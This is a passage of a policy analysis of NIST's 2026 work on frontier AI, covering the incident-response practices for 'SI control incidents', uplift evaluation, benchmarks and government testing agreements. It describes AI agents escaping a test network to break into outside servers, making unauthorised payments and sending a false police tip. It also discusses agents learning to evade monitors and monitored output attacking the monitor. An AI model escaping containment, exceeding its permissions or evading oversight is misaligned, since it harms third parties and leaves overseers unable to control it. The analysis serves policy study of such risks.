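Existing guidance dealt mainly with the first kind. The workshop's working definition came from a playbook by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US networks. It defined an incident as an event that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, the information on it, or another system it enables or creates. CISA had used nearly the same wording for an earlier exercise, reported by SecurityWeek, in which more than 50 AI experts met at a Microsoft office in Virginia to practise for an attack on an AI system.

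Suppose a developer tells an agent to solve a hacking exercise on a closed test network. The agent finds a mistake in the network's settings, reaches the internet and breaks into another company's server to look for something useful. The server's owner has suffered an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The developer has to stop the agent, find out why it acted and check whether other agents are doing the same, even though nobody has attacked its model, stolen its data or disabled its computers. If the developer's response team looks for an intruder, it will not find one. If the agent had made an unauthorised payment instead, there might be no compromised computer anywhere.

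In May, NIST's cybersecurity staff had not decided how to treat such cases. Nelson's workshop slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), listed the roles an AI system could play in an incident. It could be the victim, or it could act for the attacker or the defender, either by deceiving people or by multiplying that side's efforts. None of these roles fits an agent that acts on nobody's behalf. Nelson also asked which real incidents would justify new guidance.

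*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, reported that between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents. The executive's own count was over 80, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

On 16 October 2026 NIST's centre for evaluating frontier models, by then called CAISSI, published ten voluntary practices together with CISA and the NSA. The agencies named a new kind of event, the "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". According to the National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions without instruction and so breach the rules or safeguards that the operator set to limit the task or keep humans in control. A near-miss is an event that could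 foreseeably have become an SI control incident.

The definition depends on the word "uninstructed". If an agent obeys commands that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies treat its action as instructed, even though its operator never wanted it. The same applies if someone deliberately built a back door into the model. A criminal who asks a model to help make a weapon does not cause a control incident either. The October definition therefore covers only a small part of what Raunak and Cihon had called misuse and malfunction, but responders had the least guidance for that part.

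The old and new definitions overlap more than this contrast suggests. The federal statute that defines an incident also covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies. An agent that escapes from a test network could easily violate those policies, so many control incidents arguably fit the existing law. The more useful change is in what investigators look for. The agencies want voluntary reports to focus on the agent's unauthorized actions and the reasons for them, which a report on a compromised computer might leave out.

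### What NIST could borrow for the October practices

Much of the form came from older NIST documents. The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Three of these are also functions in the Cybersecurity Framework, and the agencies cited version 2.0 throughout.

The more direct source was SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. Nelson traces its history to a 1991 publication. The latest revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced one from August 2012. NIST wrote the revision as a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework for incident response teams. At the May workshop, Nelson spoke about how to update the guide, and Rekhi opened and closed the day.

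The agencies therefore started with decades of advice on handling intruders, but they had to adapt it to AI agents launched by their own operators. The table compares practices familiar to any incident response team with some specific to AI, as the National Law Review describes them.

| Stage | Familiar from ordinary incident response | Specific to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give each system only the access it needs, and hold drills | Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the controls frequently |
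| Detect | Monitor activity and protect the logs | Treat a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor |
| Respond | Preserve evidence and cancel stolen credentials | Pause similar agents, and have models from another family check the facts |
| Recover | Rebuild from a version known to be sound | Avoid teaching the model to repeat or hide what it did |
| Report | Tell those affected and meet legal duties | Share control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA |

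The recovery practice has to deal with a problem that older guides to conventional intrusions did not. Restoring a server from a clean copy does not change how an intruder will behave next time, but when an agent misbehaves during training, the model can learn from the developer's response. Penalizing the agent only when a monitor catches it might make the agent better at avoiding the monitor.

NIST also had little existing agreement on monitoring to draw from. Earlier in 2026 it had published a report on monitoring AI systems already in use, based on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, the obstacles included a lack of widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, few ways to share information about incidents and a shortage of specialists.

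Developers' conduct over the summer suggests that they had no settled practice on notifying victims either. The Mitiga executive writes in the TechRadar article that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. If NIST had published only what companies already did, the test it applied to the privacy appendix in 2014, it would have had little to say about notification.

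CAISI also had experience of its own to draw on, which NIST lacked in 2013. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices were based partly on the centre's secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards. Those tests gave NIST some basis for judging developers' advice. Its staff had been unable to judge the advice they received on Dual_EC, the random-number generator that probably contained a back door.

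### Who reviewed the October practices

Members of the consortium's Task Group 8, on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, gave feedback on the text of the October practices. This is the clearest public example so far of the consortium contributing to a finished NIST document. The group was not among the six in the consortium's summer plans. According to MeriTalk, NIST intended it for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks.

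But outsiders can't tell what it contributed. Neither ExecutiveGov nor The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* names the members who gave feedback, describes what they changed, or mentions a public draft. In 2013 a reader could trace the privacy dispute from NIST's first method to the lawyer's letter that replaced it. The public couldn't do the same if a developer persuaded NIST in 2026 to weaken a practice on shutting down agents.

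Even the official report on the workshop, NIST IR 8621, seems to have come too late to help. It summarises what participants said in May. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* announces the report and mentions the October practices, so NIST probably published the report after the practices. NIST presumably wrote most of the report before October, because it still describes the practices and Task Group 8 as plans. For the Cybersecurity Framework, by contrast, NIST had published its analysis of the first answers before the second workshop.

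The report shows that participants had considered problems that conventional guidance handles badly. An agent may have access to many connected services, so disconnecting one computer may not stop it. It may also behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident. Companies need records of prompts and outputs to investigate, but those records may contain people's private information. These points fit well with the October practices on evidence and containment, but the agencies could also have arrived at those practices from the summer's incidents.

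The best defence of the way NIST worked is that it was fast. AI agents were already breaking into other organisations' systems, and advice that arrived in late 2027 would have been little use to those organisations. According to the dates in NIST's *Incident Response*, the last revision of SP 800-61 took exactly a year from public draft to final text, even though it was an update to an established guide. NIST can also revise voluntary practices if they turn out badly.

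Still, NIST could have held a short public comment period. At the time, it was running a much more open process on applying the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It published a preliminary draft in December 2025, held a workshop in January and received more than 1,400 comments, according to a discussion paper by NIST (2026). The comments supported the project and asked for practical guidance that built on existing cybersecurity practice. The public had less say in the October document, even though it relied less on established practice and more on NIST's own judgement.

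The choice of reviewers may also have affected whom the practices serve. The Vanguard USA reports that CISA said they were mainly for organisations working on unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The Mitiga executive objects that none of the victims on his list were training or testing an agent at the time. He adds that the layers the agencies tell operators to monitor do not include accounts and access credentials, through which a deployed agent does much of its work. His company has an interest in selling security to potential victims, and the agencies do tell developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target. But he is right that a hospital or police force would find little in the practices on how to recognise an intruding agent, a gap that a task group of developers and evaluators was unlikely to notice.

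NIST has plans that could fill some of this gap. It intends to update SP 800-61 to cover attacks on AI systems and may add a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It also wants to set up a wider group to exchange lessons and run exercises. MeriTalk reports that the plans have no deadlines.

The NSA was at least publicly named as a joint publisher, whereas with Dual_EC it appeared only in the acknowledgements. A weakness would also be hard to hide in this advice, as in the Cybersecurity Framework, because any competent engineer can judge it. The NSA's role in receiving incident reports is more sensitive. The ban on regulating companies with information they give NIST applies to NIST's work on critical-infrastructure cybersecurity. It is unclear whether the ban also covers a voluntary report about an AI agent that made an unauthorised payment, or a report sent to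 the NSA.

No public evidence yet shows that anyone has used the October practices. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. Its lead author, Frances Green, belongs to a consortium task force and advises companies on AI, so she has reasons to think the document is important. But lawyers made the same prediction about the Cybersecurity Framework in 2015, and that prediction largely came true.

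### The draft on measuring uplift

On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published the draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). Uplift is the difference AI makes to what people can do. A developer might want to know, for example, whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, or how much faster a programmer can work with it.

Researchers could measure a chatbot's uplift by giving 200 people the same task and letting half of them use the chatbot. If 30 of the 100 people with the chatbot succeed, and 20 of the 100 without it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. But with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

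The result also depends on choices that have little to do with the model. Experts may gain less than beginners because they already know how to do the task. The gap between people with and without a chatbot will shrink if those without one can search the internet, and it may grow if those with one get a day's training. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model competently and report very different figures. Shared practices would make it easier to tell whether different results came from the models or only from how the studies were run.

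NIST had less to build on for this document than for the other two. In January 2026 CAISSI had released a draft on automated benchmarks, sets of tasks that a computer can run and score. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* that benchmarks work best when the tasks are structured, stable and easy to check, and less well when people are part of the test. Uplift studies always involve people. They are also slower and more expensive than benchmarks, and the developer may have released a more capable model by the time researchers finish one.

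CAISSI returned to public comment with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The 90-day comment period is 30 days longer than the one for the benchmark draft, and twice as long as companies had for the preliminary Cybersecurity Framework. Independent researchers, who can't join the consortium as individuals, can therefore object to a proposed method before NIST settles on it. Their criticism could be especially valuable here, because an outsider can find a flaw in a study's design by reading the draft, much as cryptographers found flaws in ciphers without access to anyone's laboratory.

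## Where frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

NIST has used much the same method for AI as for its earlier subjects, but it may suit frontier AI less well. Developers have few established safety practices to share, and researchers dispute how to measure the results. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they keep the newest ones secret. Mistakes by these companies can hurt outsiders more than the companies themselves, and the technology changes faster than NIST usually writes standards. Most of these problems existed in some form in cybersecurity. Secrecy is the hardest problem for a consortium to handle, and NIST has dealt with it through separate agreements whose results the public seldom sees.

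### Whether there is settled practice to collect

NIST could write the Cybersecurity Framework in a year because it took most of the content from standards that companies already followed. A company that wanted to list its computers could choose among five documents on how to do it.

A company that wants to know whether its AI agent is safe has much less to choose from. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluation, says in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way, such as sending the customer's passport details to the wrong website.

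Simpler tests have a similar problem. Smith (2026) describes consistent standards for automated benchmarks as "still in their infancy" in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. In late November 2026, NIST was still asking the public how researchers should measure uplift.

Keeping an agent under control is still partly ordinary security work. According to the National Law Review, the October practices for AI incidents include strict lists of the network addresses an agent may contact, computing environments that the developer discards after one use, and "canaries", which are traps that raise an alarm if an agent gets out.

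Other practices are new, and there is little experience with them. For example, before restarting an agent after an incident, a developer should check that the improved controls would have caught the problem, perhaps by replaying what the agent did. This test is sensible, but it shows only that the controls would stop the same behaviour again, and a more capable agent may try something else.

The lack of settled practice is therefore a bigger obstacle to evaluating models than to containing them, and it should shrink with time, as it did for supply-chain risks in the Cybersecurity Framework. Work on AI evaluation has begun to produce shared guidance, such as the key practices from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science that NIST lists among its news.

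### Whether anyone can check the results

In the cipher competition, anyone could publish an attack and anyone else could check the mathematics. Claims about AI models are harder to settle, because people can agree on a score and still disagree about what it means.

One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI built it with CAISSI, the NIST centre known as CAISI until autumn 2026, under a two-party CRADA. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored roughly 67 percent.

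That 67 percent could be the model's accuracy on these 600 questions or an estimate of its accuracy on all similar questions. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that NIST separates the two. If the 600 questions were a random sample, the second figure could easily be four percentage points higher or lower than the first. But experts picked the questions, so the usual formula for the margin of error may not apply. Neither figure measures how much the model would help someone make a chemical weapon.

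Scale also found that the models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed considerably from the experts'. Models often answered questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Developers could disagree about whether that is a failure of the safeguards or is acceptable because most people who ask such questions are students, and a better benchmark would not settle the disagreement.

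NIST started a broader programme of tests in July 2026, called AI Technology Evaluation. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), an organisation can take part by supplying a dataset that nobody else has, with a task to perform on it, or by submitting a model for testing. NIST keeps the data to itself so that developers can't train their models on the answers. It plans to publish each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty.

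The programme is still very small, having opened with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* lists the first subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. None of these is obviously a test of whether a model is dangerous. MeriTalk reports that the first models will handle images as well as text. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks in four phases, but has set no dates for them. For now it warns that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones.

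If the test data were public, developers could train on it and the scores would lose their value. But if the data is secret, outsiders can't find and correct a badly worded question or a wrong answer, as they could find a flaw in a cipher. They have to trust NIST and whoever supplied the data.

NIST is also working on tests that organisations design for themselves. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the TEVV-Athlon, a draft four-stage method in which each organisation chooses tests that fit its own aims. This method resembles the Profiles in the Cybersecurity Framework and has the same drawback. A hospital may learn a lot from a test it designed but will struggle to compare its results with another hospital's.

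Cybersecurity has a measurement problem too. It still has no accepted measure of whether the Cybersecurity Framework reduced harm, but the Framework spread anyway. AI is in some ways easier to study, because a laboratory can give the same model the same task a thousand times, whereas nobody can rerun a company's year of cyberattacks. The new programme also compares named products in public, which companies resisted in the Cybersecurity Framework. It can do so because participation is voluntary, and a developer that expects a bad score can stay out.

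So AI compares unfavourably with the cipher competition, but much less so with the Cybersecurity Framework. This matters most for any plan to write a specification, because without good measurements NIST can publish general guidance but can't tell anyone that a model has failed.

### A handful of developers

NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework for a very large number of organisations, including thousands of electric utilities. By contrast, the United States had five major frontier developers in May 2026 (Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic), according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

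With so few companies, it is hard to achieve the balance that federal policy expects of a consensus process. Most people who have run the largest models work for one of the developers, and each developer has something close to a veto. Thousands of utilities could still follow NIST's advice if one ignored it, but if one leading AI developer ignores it, a large part of the frontier is left uncovered and competitors have a reason to ignore it too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that the government's voluntary tests of new models could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

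A small group can also make agreements with few outsiders involved. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, says the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is supposed to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have kept to it. Company representatives have since met officials to discuss the next steps. By contrast, any small business could come to a NIST workshop in 2013 and complain that the framework did not suit it.

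But having few developers also has advantages. NIST can talk to every major US developer and will notice if one is missing. Its first testing agreements, in 2024, covered two companies, and by May 2026 they covered all five that Tom's Hardware listed. Nobody could have produced such a list for the Cybersecurity Framework, because the agencies responsible for each sector had not measured who used it.

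A bigger problem is that the group doesn't include every important developer. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce secretary that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind the leading American ones. He was particularly worried about Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot has released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so others can run it themselves. If Khanna's estimate is right, a safety practice that only the five American companies follow would cover the most dangerous capabilities for only a few months before they became available elsewhere.

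### Models that a consortium cannot see

Members of NIST's cybersecurity projects lend products that are already on sale. In frontier AI, the model that most needs testing is often one that nobody outside the company has used, and developers are unlikely to share such a model with a consortium that includes their competitors.

The government therefore tests these models separately. The first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

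On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them "ongoing" and said they reflected updated memoranda of understanding.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test a model before its public release, assess it again afterwards, and do research with the developer. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what a model was able to do as well as what it refused to do.

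The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a government group on AI and national security. A consortium with universities and charities among its members could hardly work this way. The announcement does not specify how long CAISI gets for each test, or what a developer must do if the testers find something dangerous.

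A month later, President Trump gave other agencies the lead on testing models for hacking ability. In his order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. CAISI was already the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, but under the order the lead agencies only have to consult NIST.

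Outsiders know very little about how this scheme works. Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House had finalised it by early August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government that month. Officials then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

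There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and might help criminals. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The paper suggests using non-profit research centres, such as one run by MITRE, as independent assessors. NIST had a similar problem when it accepted the NSA's advice on Dual_EC without being able to check it. This time, an honest error or political pressure is more likely than a back door, but an independent check would help with those as well.

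CAISI's own findings also became harder to see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute in July. In August Khanna, a political opponent of the administration, asked the Commerce secretary about press reports that CAISI had removed documentation on its testing agreements. He was right to worry about stability, because two directors had left since April, one after four days and the other after three months.

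By November the centre still had no permanent head. It has largely stopped publishing the results of its tests on particular models, but it released the incident practices in October and the uplift draft in November, so the Associated Press's report that it had stopped publishing its research is too broad. The Associated Press also reported that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

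The consortium can still be useful despite secrecy, because its members and the government's testers can do different jobs. Members can develop a test on older or openly available models, and the testers can try it on the secret ones, then share a general lesson without identifying the model. This seems to have happened already, since the October practices drew partly on the centre's secure tests. Working with secrets is also less new than it appears, because the 1986 law on research agreements always allowed a federal laboratory to protect a partner's secrets, though the NCCoE chose not to receive any.

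All of this depends on the centre being free to report what it learns. If a test gives misleading results on an unreleased model and the centre can't tell the consortium, the members will keep refining a test that doesn't work.

### Who suffers when a company is careless

A company that neglects its cybersecurity is often the first victim, so it has a reason to take good advice even if nobody forces it to. An AI developer's agent can break into someone else's network while the developer's own computers keep running normally. The National Law Review describes the AI system as the source of this new kind of incident, rather than the target, as a system is in an ordinary one.

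A hypothetical example shows why this matters for voluntary guidance. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and removes a 10 percent chance of a $50 million loss. On average it saves $5 million, so a company that would bear the whole loss should pay for it. If the company would bear only a tenth of the loss and others the rest, its own average saving is $500,000. It would do better financially to skip the precaution, even though society would lose. An agency that collected common practice from such companies would find that few took the precaution.

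AI already puts organizations other than its developers at risk. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The attacks targeted these bodies' networks rather than the developers' own. The article does not identify the attackers or the models, so these cases may have more to do with criminals than with careless developers.

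This contrast understates how far cybersecurity failures reach beyond the organization where they occur. When a power company's network fails, homes and hospitals lose electricity. A clinic that loses its patients' records exposes people who had no say in how it protected those records. Criminals can take over a badly protected computer and use it to attack others, sometimes without the owner noticing. The health-care companies that helped write the HIPAA Security Rule wanted strict rules partly because a careless partner could expose everyone's data.

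AI developers have much the same reason as a bank to keep thieves out, because theft of a model would hurt its owner directly. They may also lose business if the government intervenes. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

The difference is therefore one of degree, but that should not reassure NIST. In cybersecurity, its method worked least well on privacy, where outsiders bore most of the harm and NIST withdrew its own proposal because it did not match common practice. If developers' common practice becomes the test for AI guidance, the guidance will probably be good on preventing theft and weaker on protecting other people from an agent.

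### How fast the technology changes

NIST drafted the Cybersecurity Framework in one year and published the first revision a little over four years later. AI can change a great deal in that time. One way to track it is by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) had put the figure at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

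If the length of task that the best model can manage doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If the best model could manage a one-hour task when NIST started a year of drafting, its successor could manage an eight-hour task by the end. Over four years, task length would double twelve times, growing by a factor of 4,096, and one hour would become about two years of full-time work. Nobody has good grounds for extending the trend that far, but a four-year gap between versions looks hard to defend even if progress slows considerably.

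The eightfold figure is uncertain too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, produced the measurements behind the British estimate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered its results for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level the best models were already reaching. Its main measure requires a model to succeed only half the time, which is not good enough for many jobs, though the British institute used a stricter version that requires 80 percent.

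The choice of doubling time makes a large difference to how much a model's task length would grow while NIST was writing a document.

| NIST's work | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident practices, five months from workshop to publication | 3.3 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Cybersecurity Framework, one year | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |
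| AI Risk Management Framework, 18 months | About 70 times | 23 times | 7 times |

Tests can go out of date even faster than guidance. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest test of hacking ability so far. The Jakarta Post reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved it, one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, in just over five hours without human help. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute said. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company. But once a model has solved a test completely, the test can't show how much further its abilities go, and the institute described its findings as a lower bound.

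Some advice still applies as agents take on longer tasks. An agent that can work for eight hours should still have access only to what it needs, and its developer should still keep a record of what it does. The Cybersecurity Framework lasted partly because it described results and left the methods to others. NIST can also work faster than it did in 2013, as the incident practices showed, although it apparently saved time by skipping a public draft.

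The cipher competition is a more interesting comparison because NIST faced exponential growth there too. The new cipher's shortest keys are 72 bits longer than the old cipher's, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. Computing speed would therefore have to double 72 times before that attack became as easy as it was against the old cipher. NIST could calculate the safety margin in advance and make it enormous. Nobody knows how to do the same for the controls on an AI agent. A developer can add a second monitor or restrict network access further, but it can't calculate how many generations of models these controls will work for.

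### The cases compared

The AI projects differ from the earlier cases in who took part, what they had to contribute, whether the result sets requirements that someone can fail, and what led people to use it.

| Case | Who took part | What they contributed | Can anyone fail it? | What led people to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher competition | Designers from twelve countries and any cryptographer who wanted to attack their work | Royalty-free designs and published attacks | Yes | Confidence in the cipher, government purchasing and product validation |
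| Dual_EC | NIST and the NSA, with the NSA dominant | Draft text and the NSA's constants | Yes | Product validation and default settings in some software |
| Smart grid panel | More than 680 organisations in 22 categories | Staff time, with no duty to adopt anything | Some of the listed standards, but not the catalog | Voluntary choice, after the energy regulator declined to make rules |
| Cybersecurity Framework | Mostly companies and trade associations | Comments and workshop discussion | No | A presidential order for federal agencies, legal defences and customers' demands |
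| Zero trust project | 24 technology companies | Products and engineers | No, it gives examples | Unclear, though NIST says several agencies have used it |
| Genome Editing Consortium | More than 40 members, including the regulator | An annual fee or its equivalent, and laboratory work | Reference samples would reveal errors, but the vocabulary has no pass mark | The need for evidence that regulators will trust |
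| AI consortium | More than 280 organisations, including most leading US developers | A small fee and staff time | No finished standard yet | Too early to tell |
| AI Risk Management Framework | More than 240 organisations sent comments | Comments and workshop discussion | No | Legal defences in some states |
| AI incident practices | Over 400 workshop participants, a consortium task group and two security agencies | Discussion and unpublished feedback | No | Too early to tell |
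| Draft on measuring uplift | Anyone who comments by February 2027 | Comments | No | Unfinished |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Five US developers | Access to models, some of them unreleased | No public pass mark | Developers want early warning of problems, and the government wants to know what models can do |
| AI Technology Evaluation | Volunteers | Private datasets or models | It gives scores but no pass mark | Too early to tell |
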